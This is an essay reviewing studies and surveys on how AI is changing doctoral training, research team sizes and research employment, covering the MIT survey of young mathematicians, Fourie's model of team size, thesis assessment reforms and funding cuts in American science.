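Some particle physicists think students already spend too much time writing code. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) argues that software engineering became a large part of their training almost by accident, as the experiments produced more data. If agents wrote the code, students could sooner spend their time as professors do, developing physical intuition, asking good questions and deciding whether a result is trustworthy. They would still have to understand and check the code.

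This plan is attractive, but most of the professors who now judge analyses without writing code wrote a lot of it when they were young. Nobody knows whether students can develop the same judgement without that experience. It is a bad sign that the programmers who let AI write their code did badly on a debugging quiz afterwards, but they had spent about half an hour on the task, and a doctorate takes years.

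### The supervisor's sums

Supervisors also have their own reasons to use AI instead of delegating to a junior researcher. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) applies Garicano and Rayo's (2025) result about on-the-job training to economics. Such training survives only if a junior's work on delegated tasks is worth at least as much as the time the senior spends supervising and teaching. Once a senior can do the routine work with AI in less time than it takes to instruct a novice, the novice's work no longer makes up for the time spent teaching.

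Suppose the head of the antibiotic laboratory needs a new analysis script every four months. Writing one alone takes ten hours. Teaching a new student to write the first script takes six hours of the supervisor's time, and the second takes four. After that, the supervisor only needs an hour to check each script. These numbers are invented. The table adds up the supervisor's hours.

| Scripts so far | Supervisor writes them | Student writes them | Model writes them, two hours' checking each | Model writes them, one hour's checking each |
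|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 30 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 12 | 120 | 20 | 24 | 12 |

Before AI models, a student saved the supervisor time from the first script. If a model's script takes the supervisor two hours to specify and check, the student doesn't break even until the eighth script, in the third year of the doctorate. If it takes one hour, the student never catches up, despite learning just as fast as before.

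The table leaves out what happens after the doctorate. The student can use the ability to tell a good analysis from a bad one for another thirty years, usually at another university or in a company. Because the supervisor does the teaching but other people get most of the benefit, the field can run short of trained people even if each supervisor makes a sensible choice.

Many supervisors would teach students even if it took more time than it saved them. *AI and the Research-Education Environment of Physics* (2026) argues that a doctorate exists to educate the student as well as to speed up the supervisor's research. AI could also save supervisors time by explaining things they used to explain themselves, or make students' work more valuable. The average economics paper credited more research assistants in 2025 than in 2022, so apprenticeship hasn't visibly collapsed in that field, although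 acknowledgements don't show how much anyone taught the assistants.

### The MIT survey

Training new researchers also requires people who want to be trained. Three graduate students in MIT's mathematics department published a survey about this on 29 October 2026. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the students had planned only to poll their own department and write it a letter about AI. The questionnaire spread to nearly 60 universities, most of them American, and 268 graduate students and postdocs answered it anonymously.

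The question about careers was whether the probability of continuing in academic mathematics after the PhD or postdoc had increased or decreased "over the last couple of months". *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) and *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) report the main results.

| Subject of the question | Gloomier answer | More cheerful answer |
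|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Motivation for research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Many respondents use AI anyway. Of those who described their use, 85% used it to search the literature and 54% to prove specific results. According to DeepTech, about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription, mostly because they feared falling behind. One respondent thought a university would soon weigh hiring a postdoc for $40,000 a year against buying a professor $2,000 of computing.

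The survey can't support Romero's reading that the field is dying. The three students themselves warn that respondents volunteered and aren't a representative sample. People who choose to answer a questionnaire about the troubles AI causes are probably more troubled than their classmates. The career question also measures the direction of a change but not its size, so somebody who went from 90% sure of staying to 85% counts the same as somebody who went from 60% to 10%.

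Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a summer in which AI models seemed to prove a decades-old conjecture every week, until OpenAI announced on 8 September that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The survey respondents were describing their mood after these events, and it could recover. It could also have got worse since, because the survey came out before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

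Stated intentions also don't show how many people will leave. Although 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, 8% had decided to and 56% were undecided, according to Radar Digital. *Before the Exodus?* reports a similar shock among young biomedical scientists after American science funding policy changed in early 2025. Barely half of the 916 doctoral students and postdocs surveyed said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier. The two surveys measure different things, so they can't show which shock was bigger, but both show how quickly plans shift after bad news.

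The survey is still decent evidence that many young mathematicians are seriously discouraged. If even some of them leave, the field loses people it has spent years training.

### What supervisors and students describe

In a column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, Po-Ling Loh, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, wrote that a model helped her in February with a proof that might have taken her a week, but it made silly mistakes, such as declaring a convex function concave. By May, she wrote, GPT-5.5 could generate sophisticated papers in days, and by July GPT-5.6 could do it in hours or even minutes. Loh felt fairly calm about her own future, since she would still enjoy teaching. But she could no longer picture a research career for the students and postdocs she mentors, because universities judge them on how much they publish and how fast.

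When asked for advice, Ken Ono, a prominent number theorist, recommended encouraging doctoral students to explore other fields and careers outside universities. He predicted that theoretical research in mathematics would shrink to a small fraction of its current size within three to five years. Two days after OpenAI's September announcement, Quanta Magazine's columnist watched him tell some 150 people at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. The audience was angry and kept interrupting. Ono now works for an AI start-up, which gives him a stake in the forecast, but another mathematician has acted on a similar concern. Koberda reports that Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students, for fear that a conventional project would prepare them for a career that won't exist in recognizable form.

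The respondents to the MIT survey describe more ordinary harm. When one student brought questions to a supervisor, the supervisor kept telling them to ask the AI. Several professors sent another young researcher AI-generated proofs to check, which is useful work but a strange way to train someone. A third respondent's group showed a visitor a problem it had spent months on, and they all agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later the visitor emailed a complete AI-generated proof. Some respondents have since stopped talking about unfinished work or listing future directions in their papers. Beginners lose the most from this secrecy, because they learn what is worth trying largely from other people's unfinished work.

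Other students say that AI has helped them learn. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, says in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that he used to face "a giant textbook for 500 pages" before he could tell whether an unfamiliar area was useful to him. Now a model points him to the right results, and he is more motivated to read them because he knows that he needs them. In *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, seewoo5 (2026), a Berkeley doctoral student, describes using ChatGPT almost every day to check whether somebody has already proved a result, sometimes in Russian or Chinese papers that the student can't read, and to work on lemmas that would be easy but tedious to prove. But seewoo5 holds back from using it on the most important questions, "because I still need more training".

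Both students let AI find things and then do the hard thinking themselves, which is close to what Koberda means by productive offloading. The MIT mathematician Pavel Etingof recommended much the same in *Use of AI in mathematical research* (May 2026), where his main principle is to use AI to know more mathematics. The students' accounts are encouraging, but nobody has tested whether either student learned faster than they would have otherwise. Other advice in seewoo5's essay has aged quickly. The essay suggests that students whose thesis problems are solved by AI learn from the solution and move to harder problems until they reach one that AI can't solve. That was reasonable in March 2026, when seewoo5 had not seen AI solve any major open problem.

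Many students seem to set similar limits on AI use. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (Angelini and Lyrvall, 2026) analysed *Nature*'s May and June 2025 survey of 3,785 doctoral students in the sciences and medicine. It grouped them by how comfortable they were with AI in five research activities.

| Attitude | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Comfortable with AI for literature, much less so for writing, data or designing experiments | 44% |
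| Uncomfortable with all five | 34% |
| Comfortable with all five | 16% |
| Mostly "don't know" | 7% |

Students in their first two years were no more likely than later students to hold any of these attitudes. These students also volunteered, and their comfort with AI doesn't show how much they use it. The line also fails to protect one beginner's task, reading the literature, which is how students find out what a field considers interesting. A summary may be enough for an experienced researcher, but a beginner doesn't yet know what it leaves out.

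### What a thesis can still prove

A good thesis used to be fairly reliable evidence that its author could do research, since hardly anyone could have written it otherwise. Koberda argues that this inference no longer holds, even for students who never used AI, because readers can't tell them apart from those who did. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang looked for AI writing in the dissertations of nearly everyone who earned an American STEM doctorate from 2019 to 2026. They found none before 2023 and some in 29% of those filed in 2026, according to Weinberg's *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (2026). They mostly analysed abstracts, and used a sample of full dissertations to confirm that abstracts were a good guide. The 29% could well include students who asked a model to fix the English in an abstract, so it is weak evidence of who did the research.

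Many universities have responded with rules, and *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (Glickenstein, 2026) compares them. The mathematics department at Notre Dame bans AI-generated content in theses and comprehensive exams unless the student has approval. Oxford's Mathematical Institute lets master's students use AI for literature searches, code assistance and grammar, but not for substantive writing or for interpreting mathematics. At Arizona State, each student's committee decides. Glickenstein notes that most such rules depend on students obeying them, because they change what students may do but not how students are assessed.

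Koberda would change how students are assessed. Timed qualifying exams, which students must pass before they start a thesis, would normally stay free of AI. Perhaps 20% to 30% of each exam would test judgement, for example by asking students to find the flaw in a plausible proof or say which of two similar definitions is right. Koberda wants programmes to alternate between an *independent mode*, in which students work without AI to build or test a skill, and an *augmented mode*, in which they may use it aggressively. In his model, a thesis would explain where the problem came from, which approaches failed and what the student delegated to machines. Examiners would then change a hypothesis during the defence and ask what no longer holds.

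Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, would also give oral exams, talks and mentoring more weight in both training and hiring. Storey (2026), in *When AI writes the doctoral thesis*, wants examiners to treat the oral defence as a real test rather than a ceremony. Some business schools have already brought back oral defences, according to *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

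A searching oral exam should reveal whether students have learned, because it is hard to pass without understanding the material. It gives them a reason to learn but doesn't teach them. Koberda concedes that nerves, language and disability affect how people perform, and that powerful professors can manipulate judgement more easily than a count of theorems, by declaring that their own students have taste. None of these proposals comes with evidence that students trained this way turn out better. Glickenstein cites a finding that researchers know little about which qualifying exams worked well, even before AI, and Koberda expects it to take many years to work out how to keep students from handing work to AI too early.

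Reformers hope to train mathematicians who explain and organize what machines prove, but more than half of the survey's respondents said they would rather leave the profession if research came down to digesting AI's proofs. Yet they seem to value understanding, which they ranked above solving problems among their reasons for choosing mathematics. Some doubted that anyone would pay many young people to explain proofs, or that even that job would last long before AI took it over.

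### A summer in Duluth

*All Quiet on the AI Front* (Defant, Hodges and Kravitz, 2026) is the most detailed report from people who have tried to adapt to AI. It describes what happened to ten students in 2026 at a summer programme for undergraduates at the University of Minnesota Duluth. The programme has run since 1977 and imitates a doctorate in nine weeks, with each student working alone on an open problem and presenting progress every week.

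A month before the students arrived, the mentors gave twenty candidate problems to ChatGPT 5.4 Pro, with little more prompting than telling it to keep trying. It settled eight. Some of the solutions would have made excellent undergraduate or even doctoral papers if a person had found them. The mentors discarded the problems on which it had made real progress. The remaining problems were harder than usual, and slow progress frustrated some students. The mentors later regretted discarding so many. A student can learn from a problem that a machine has solved, just as graduate students elsewhere learn from problems that their supervisors more or less know how to solve.

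The mentors didn't ban AI, partly because they couldn't have enforced a ban fairly. They told students to use it freely for literature searches, code and examples, but to think hard for about a day before asking it how to solve anything. The puzzle experiment in which people gained a little more if they worked longer before asking for help weakly supports this rule. Only a minority of the students used AI frequently, and many solved difficult problems with hardly any help from it.

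AI did the most harm when students asked it for judgement. Some spent a lot of effort on unpromising conjectures that a model had suggested. Others gave up too soon because a model had described their problem as difficult, and a few succeeded where it had rated success unlikely. In some of the best projects, students had to explore a newly defined object and find their own questions. This gave them practice at the kind of judgement that AI had got wrong, although the approach suited some students much better than others.

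The programme also found a way to reduce teaching time without taking the practice away from students. Hodges used Claude to build an editor that reads a draft and returns four files of comments, on everything from typos to the overall structure. It never rewrites anything, so each student has to decide what to change. Drafts reached the human readers in much better shape, and in one case the editor found a gap in a proof that might have taken a person weeks to notice. The supervisor spends less than the six hours of teaching in the earlier table, and the student still writes the script. Some students, however, avoided making these decisions by accepting every suggestion and resubmitting until the editor returned no more comments.

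With only ten students and no comparison group, it isn't possible to tell whether the rules worked, and the people judging the results had designed the programme. Duluth also had two directors, four research advisors and twenty visitors for those ten students, which few departments could match. Oral exams, harder-to-find problems and careful reading of drafts all take up senior people's time, so most of these reforms make training more work for supervisors who already have an easier way to get the research done. Somebody else will probably have to pay for the extra time. DeepTech reports that the Simons Foundation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced $15 million in October for workshops, checking AI-assisted results and drawing up standards. A commenter on Tao's blog calculated that the same money would fund a few dozen two-year postdocs.

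## Does AI reduce the number of people research needs?

The number of researchers who will be funded in ten years depends on how much of the work AI takes over and how much more research people want once it gets cheaper. Tractors let one farmer work far more land, but people can eat only so much, so farms ended up with far fewer workers. In *AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming*, Lemire (2026) applies this comparison to universities and expects smaller teams to win. The comparison holds only if demand for research is limited, as demand for food is.

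### Scale and substitution

When AI makes research cheaper, machines do a larger share of the work, which economists call the *substitution effect*. Laboratories can also afford to do more research, which is the *scale effect*. Software that counts colonies, for example, takes over part of a technician's work, but the laboratory may need the technician for the additional experiments.

*AI and the Research Team*, by the Stellenbosch University economist Fourie, combines the two effects in a model. Fourie wanted to reconcile two observations. Projects that use AI tend to have larger teams, yet a single mathematician directing AI can now finish work that used to take several people.

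In the model, a laboratory has one leader, who supplies judgement, and team members who supply execution, such as running experiments, writing code and collecting data. More execution gives more output, but with diminishing returns, because the leader's attention is limited. The number *β* measures how fast output grows with execution. If *β* is 0.6, 10% more execution gives about 6% more output. The number *r* is the cost of having AI do a task divided by the cost of having a team member do it. If *r* is 0.1, AI costs a tenth as much.

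Suppose AI does a share *s* of the tasks. A unit of execution that used to cost 1 now costs 1 − (1 − *r*)*s*. The leader expands the laboratory until another unit of execution would add no more value than it costs. When *β* is 0.6, halving the cost makes the laboratory between five and six times as large. The team members do only the tasks that AI doesn't, so their number relative to the start is

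(1 − *s*) × (1 − (1 − *r*)*s*)<sup>−1/(1 − *β*)</sup>

The first factor is the substitution effect and the second is the scale effect. If *r* is smaller than *β*, the number of team members first rises and then falls. It peaks when the automated share reaches

*s*\* = (*β* − *r*) / (*β*(1 − *r*))

If *r* is larger than *β*, AI saves too little money for the laboratory to grow much, and the team shrinks from the start. If AI is cheap, the team reaches its largest size late in automation, because each equal step removes a larger share of the team's remaining work than the one before. Automating the first 1% of tasks removes 1% of the team's work, but going from 98% to 99% removes half of the work the team has left.

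### Who pays for the extra work?

If *β* = 0.6, *r* = 0.1 and every task is *codifiable*, the peak is at 0.5/0.54, or about 93% of tasks. A task is codifiable if somebody can specify it well enough for software to do it. The second and third columns of the table follow Fourie's model. The last two use the same costs but hold either the laboratory's budget or its amount of work at the starting level.

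| Share of tasks automated | Work done, in the model | Team members, in the model | Team members on a fixed budget | Team members for a fixed amount of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 93% (the peak) | 88 | 6.5 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, the team peaks at more than six times its original size, but only because the laboratory does 88 times as much work, at nearly 15 times the original cost. On a fixed grant, the laboratory could afford only six times as much work, and the team would be less than half its original size.

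On a fixed budget, the team shrinks from the first automated task, because the money the laboratory spends on AI is no longer available for people. When AI does 93% of the tasks at a tenth of the cost, it takes up 56% of the budget, which leaves 44% of the jobs. To keep everyone, the laboratory would need its budget to grow by 10% when AI does half the tasks, to more than double at 93%, and to grow about elevenfold at 99%.

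Funders might well pay for more research if each dollar bought more of it. But in Fourie's model, a laboratory can sell its fifteenth unit of output for as much as its first, which seems optimistic for most subjects. The model also holds pay constant, as Fourie acknowledges. If every laboratory tried to hire six times as many people, salaries would rise and they would hire fewer than that.

The size of the peak also depends heavily on *β*, which nobody has measured well. Fourie's forecasts use values from 0.4 to 0.8. With AI at a tenth of the cost, the largest team is 1.7 times its original size at the bottom of that range and about 900 times at the top. The point at which the peak occurs changes much less, from 83% automated to 97%. So the model gives good reason to expect that teams could grow and then shrink, but it's not much use for predicting how large they will get.

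### Tasks that still need a person

Some tasks cannot be codified, such as handling samples in the antibiotic laboratory. Fourie calls the share of tasks that will always need a person *φ*, and shows that if *φ* is above a threshold, the team grows toward a long-run size and never shrinks. With the values used above, the threshold is only 7.4%. If a fifth of a laboratory's tasks needed a person, its team would grow to almost five times its original size, provided it could grow freely.

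On a fixed budget, the same laboratory would keep about 71% of its team after AI had taken over 80% of the tasks. AI is so cheap that most of the money it saves would go to paying people for the tasks it can't do. This assumes that the laboratory has useful bench work for its team and that the people who used to write code can learn to do it.

To rank real fields, Fourie scored 3,600 abstracts of papers from 2015 and 2019 by whether the work was physical, giving 0 to theory and software and 1 to laboratory, field or clinical work. The average score was zero in algebra and theoretical computer science and above 0.9 in organic chemistry. Seven of the 30 fields fell below the threshold, including geometry, statistics and, more surprisingly, political science. Fourie expects any shrinkage to appear first in fields like these.

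### Fourie's test and forecast

The model predicts that while automation is low, teams will grow faster in fields with less physical work. Fourie tested this on 36,186 preprints by 2,279 laboratory heads, comparing how author counts changed as AI improved for those whose earlier work was more or less physical. Through December 2025, the estimated relationship was 0.19, with a standard error of 0.26. A positive estimate contradicts the prediction, but this one is too small to distinguish from zero. Provisional data through June 2026 gave a similar result.

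Fourie argues that the data come too early. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, only 20% regularly used coding agents, and use had not surged until late December 2025. Teams also form long before their preprints appear. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the data so far give the model no support, since they would look much the same if it were wrong.

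The forecast rests on METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete half the time, with length measured by how long people take. Fourie assumes that if a typical codifiable research task takes eight hours, AI covers half of such tasks once it can handle eight-hour ones. To cover 93%, it must handle tasks of about 100 hours. Across a range of assumptions about task length, cost and *β*, the median forecast is that fully codifiable teams peak in early 2027, with a 90% interval from mid-2026 to early 2028. If researchers take six months to two years to adopt the tools and publish, the median moves to mid-2028.

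These dates assume that researchers eventually hand over nearly everything AI can do. If they stop somewhere between 80% and 100% of codifiable tasks, team size has about an even chance of ever peaking. Liao and colleagues found in November 2026 that scientists were still closely involved in carrying out their research, so most are probably some way from that level. Fourie plans to test the forecast in 2030 using author counts in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science. But author counts would miss growth in laboratories that run more projects with the same number of authors on each.

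Every laboratory in the model keeps its leader, however good AI becomes. In the lecture *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) asks why anyone who expects AI to replace research assistants should assume that it will stop before reaching graduate students and professors. Goldsmith-Pinkham is an optimist about AI, but the question is a serious problem for the model, because if AI can also supply judgement, the leader's job is no safer than anyone else's.

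If one person with AI can do what a team used to do, former team members could run their own one-person laboratories. Teams would then shrink while the number of researchers stayed the same, provided somebody paid them. At a meeting of about 40 people at OpenAI's offices in August 2026, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt described a worst case, which he considers unlikely, in which AI produces so much research that there is little reason to keep human experts. According to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI mentioned other possibilities that the group had discussed, including hundreds of people working with AI on one problem, as software engineers do.

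### Who can do a task, and how many people it takes

Fourie's model treats team members as interchangeable, so it can't predict which of them will keep their jobs. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) look at who can do each task. AI *opens* a task when it lets people without a narrow technical skill do it. In the social sciences, for instance, researchers who never learned advanced statistics may now be able to analyse their own data. AI *closes* a task when only people with rare expertise can use AI well for it, which pushes others out. Agrawal and his colleagues expect tasks to close in theoretical physics and advanced mathematical modelling, where AI may help only those who can already formulate a good hypothesis.

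That expectation, from March 2026, has held up poorly in mathematics. In July, Dmitry Rybin, a start-up founder, asked ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" on a conjecture about network flows and kept prompting it until it found a counterexample, which he then checked. If people can get research results by telling a model to keep trying, AI has opened the task to many people.

Opening a task to more people can still leave other tasks short of them. Agrawal and colleagues argue that productivity depends on how evenly scientists are spread across tasks, because a thinly staffed task holds up the others. Suppose ten people share two equally important tasks, and output is the product of the numbers working on each. With five people on each task, output is 25. If AI attracts nine of them to one task, output falls to 9. Materials science might face this problem if AI draws people toward designing new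 materials while few people are available to make them.

Laboratories can also respond to AI by hiring. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which used to take experts a lot of laboratory work. Cavalli (2024), cited by Agrawal and colleagues, found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold arrived, to check and interpret its predictions. This is the scale effect in a field with plenty of physical work, and it would be harder to find in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

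Even where AI opens a task to more people, Bianchini and Coroama expect each team to need fewer of them for it.

### Fewer people per task on PLOS ONE papers

Bianchini and Coroama tested this using the contribution lists of 117,211 papers that PLOS ONE published between 2018 and 2025. For each paper, they calculated what share of the team worked on each stage of research. They compared every year with 2022, controlling for the field and for the team's size, experience and international mix. They also extended the linear trend from 2018 to 2021 and checked whether later years fell below it.

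| Stage | Share of the team taking part, 2018–2019 | Share of the team taking part, 2024–2025 | Adjusted change from 2022 to 2025 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 66.5% | 65.1% | −2.6 |
| Data and coding | 39.9% | 42.6% | about 0 |
| Execution | 67.7% | 65.7% | −0.9 |
| Writing | 77.8% | 79.2% | −2.7 |
| Coordination | 39.4% | 39.2% | −1.4 |

All five stages ended up significantly below the earlier trend. Authors also took on a slightly narrower range of work, and their contributions overlapped less with those of their co-authors. These changes were almost entirely in new teams, meaning sets of authors who had never published together as a complete group. In teams that had published together before, no stage moved significantly away from its earlier trend. Bianchini and Coroama expected this because established teams have settled habits about who does what, while new teams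 can divide the work with AI in mind.

The effects are small. For a team of ten, a 2.6-point fall in participation in ideation means one fewer person helps with the ideas on every fourth paper. The raw averages barely moved. Authors still took part in about 3.2 stages each in 2024–2025, and a larger share of the team took part in writing and in data and coding than before. The evidence for a decline comes mostly from comparisons with 2022 and the earlier trend. Participation in writing, for example, rose until 2022 and then fell, but stayed above its earlier level.

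That makes the choice of trend very important. Bianchini and Coroama left 2020 and 2021 out of their raw comparison because the pandemic had disrupted scientific collaboration, but their trend line includes both years. If the pandemic temporarily led more people to take part in each stage, perhaps because they couldn't get into their laboratories and had time to help with the writing, a return to normal would look like an effect of AI. The study also has no control group, because ChatGPT became available to everyone at once. Bianchini and Coroama acknowledge this, though they know of no other development that fits the size and timing of the changes.

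The pattern across stages also doesn't match their predictions very well. They expected the strongest effects in coding, data analysis and writing, where models are most useful, and a more moderate one in ideation. Writing did fall the most, but ideation fell almost as much, and the figure for data and coding ended up where it was in 2022. The pattern across fields is puzzling too. Medicine departed from its earlier trend on all eight measures and economics on six, but computer science on only two. How new teams divide their work is probably changing, but the evidence that language models caused the change is rather weak.

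The teams also got a little smaller, from an average of 6.62 authors in 2018–2019 to 6.23 in 2024–2025. New teams shrank from 6.90 to 6.43, while teams that had worked together before grew from 4.19 to 4.85.

### Smaller teams or larger ones?

Other studies disagree about whether AI makes research teams larger or smaller. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, estimated how much AI had changed the text of 144,930 papers in PLOS and Nature journals. Papers with more signs of AI had smaller teams and authors with shorter careers, though the link with team size was weaker in the Nature journals. They also cite research that found that teams shrank after ChatGPT's release among authors who aren't native English speakers, and that single-author papers rebounded in several disciplines.

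A model could have replaced the co-author who used to correct the English. But a small team without such a co-author also has more reason to use a model, so the papers could show the same pattern even if no team lost a member. Zhang and colleagues treat their detector's results as only an indirect sign of AI use, since professional editing can leave similar traces.

By contrast, Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, found that research teams were larger when they planned to use AI. They studied proposals to a large international funding agency, including rejected ones. Projects that involved AI also spent a larger share of their budget on people and covered a wider range of tasks. The improvement in results was modest and mostly limited to the best projects.

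The two findings are compatible because they concern different uses of AI. Someone who has ChatGPT polish a manuscript needs less help with writing, but a laboratory that adds machine learning to a biology project may need a programmer and someone to prepare the data. A funding proposal is also the one occasion when researchers can ask for a bigger budget, which Fourie's laboratory needs to grow. However, ambitious projects may both include AI and ask for more people, so the comparison can't show that AI created the extra jobs. Those jobs were also only planned, and may not have been filled.

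### Research assistants and postdocs

Economics research assistants clean data, write code and run the first estimates, so theirs should be one of the first research jobs AI replaces. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, looked for signs of replacement in 11,718 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organization whose papers circulate widely before publication. The share that thanked a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% afterwards. Among authors who published in both periods, the drop was three to five percentage points.

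The decline is modest, and AI may not be the cause. The papers that thanked anybody thanked as many assistants as before. About one paper in twenty now discloses AI use, but the decline was not concentrated in the subjects with the most disclosure, except in the bureau's series on statistical methods. In that series, only 2 of 28 papers in 2026 thanked an assistant, and 8 disclosed AI use. Wallsten warns that the series is small and stood out only after a search through every programme. Another count of economics papers shows more credited assistants per paper in 2025 than in 2022, so the available counts differ on whether the number is falling or rising.

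Acknowledgements are also an imperfect measure of employment, because authors can pay an assistant without thanking them. Papers appear well after the work is done, so the newest AI agents may not have affected the figures yet.

Wallsten's own study shows why displaced jobs are hard to count. Claude read all 11,718 sets of acknowledgements and carried out the study under Wallsten's direction, and ChatGPT replicated it. A research assistant could have done the reading, so AI may have replaced a person's work. But Wallsten might never have paid someone to read so many, in which case AI made an extra study possible and nobody lost work.

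Broader data are no clearer. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment. It also reports that Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates about ten people with AI could do much of the council's analysis. Both may be right, since Furman is estimating what a team could do and the Yale analysis covers what employers have done so far.

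*How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) linked American science and engineering dissertations to graduates' later jobs. Among graduates of the same programme in the same year, those whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. This may be because students who already have an industry job lined up have less reason to labour over the prose of a thesis. The comparison also can't show whether there are fewer jobs for graduates.

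The number of American postdocs was falling before language models could have affected it. It fell from 55,748 in 2012 to 54,415 in 2022, after decades of growth, according to The Transmitter. Applications for a major postdoctoral fellowship from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, fell by 37% in the same period. The Transmitter attributes the decline to poor pay, rising living costs and bad job prospects. So a fall in the number of postdocs after 2022 would not by itself be evidence that AI had replaced them.

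### Funding cuts and teaching

AI agents spread through research while American science funding was being severely disrupted. From January 2025, the federal government froze and cancelled grants and restricted visas for foreign students. The 22-point drop in the share of young biomedical scientists who expected to stay in academia comes from a survey in March 2025. Over the same six months, the share who expected to stay in the United States fell from 93% to 72%, according to Agarwal's *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*.

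AI can't explain much of either drop, because both happened well before the surge in coding agents that Fourie describes, and among people who do much of their work at the lab bench. People can misremember their earlier opinions, but the researchers had interviewed a quarter of the respondents before the end of 2024 and checked the answers against those interviews.

Actual hiring and admissions also suffered. Agarwal attributes a 15% fall in doctoral admissions at major American research universities to uncertainty about federal funding. In a nationally representative SciOPS survey of academic scientists, 70% said they had become less able to recruit international students or postdocs since January 2025, and 56% said their funding had fallen. *Survey of US postdocs finds threefold increase in job losses* (Udesky, 2025) described the consequences for postdocs in July 2025.

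A change in how grants are paid can also cut jobs, even if the total budget is not cut. The Transmitter's *Securing the academic pipeline amid uncertain U.S. funding climate* explains that the NIH may now pay for several years of a grant at once, so fewer laboratories will get one. Suppose an agency has $10 million and each grant costs $500,000 a year for five years. The agency can support 20 laboratories this year if it pays one year at a time, but only four if it pays for all five years in advance. The laboratories that miss out may take no new students, regardless of how much they use AI.

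Economics departments are cutting back too. The American Economic Association (AEA, 2025) asked the heads of 239 departments about hiring, and 29.7% said they were under a freeze. Most of the freezes began in 2025, and 28.6% of them began in 2024. Comparing economics hiring before and after 2025 would therefore mix the effect of AI with that of the freezes. Comparing countries would be more informative, because language models reached researchers almost everywhere at about the same time, while the grant cancellations happened in the United States.

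In some subjects, demand for teaching matters at least as much as demand for research. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* has figures for 2024 graduates who had already found a job other than a postdoc.

| Field of doctorate | Mainly teaching | Mainly research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57.1% | 25.0% |
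| Applied mathematics | 28.9% | 47.8% |
| Statistics | 16.5% | 59.5% |

Many mathematicians could therefore keep their jobs even if AI proved every theorem they were working on, so long as universities still wanted people to teach calculus. But *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, a post from Washington University in St. Louis, argues that AI tutors may threaten mathematics departments more than AI provers do, because departments justify their size mostly by teaching engineers, medical students and others. The post's prediction that the middle of the profession will shrink is speculation. Still, if fewer students take calculus with a human teacher, universities may employ fewer people who also do research, and a study of research tasks alone would miss that risk.

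### The companies that build AI

Automation in industrial research has gone furthest at AI companies, because much of their research is software and their staff get the newest models first. According to Infobae's October 2026 report on Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing Claude's work.

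In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and it sells Claude, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

The figures for code fit together only if Claude's share is well above 90%. If it were exactly 90%, each engineer would still be writing four and a half times as much code by hand as in 2024, which is hard to believe when engineers now mostly direct and review. An engineer who wrote as much by hand as in 2024 would account for about 2% of a total 45 times as large, and Claude would write the other 98%. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more finished research. Code now takes so little effort to produce that people write a great deal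 they would once have done without, as Anthropic's own staff said of their dashboards and documentation.

None of these figures measures employment. A rising headcount at Anthropic would not show that AI creates research jobs either, because a company with more customers and more money hires people anyway. To separate AI's effect from the effect of growth, we would need to know how many people Anthropic would have hired to do the same amount of research without Claude.

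AI companies are closer to Fourie's model than to the fixed-budget case, because they can raise more money when cheaper research makes more projects worthwhile. A university laboratory with a fixed grant usually can't, so it could start to lose people at a level of automation where an AI company is still hiring.

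## Does AI-assisted research leave people understanding more?

A country that employs fewer researchers could still get more research done if AI produces results faster than people used to. Saving researchers' time is a gain if the aim of research is to produce results, but if the aim is for people to understand things, the research is unfinished until someone has absorbed the results.

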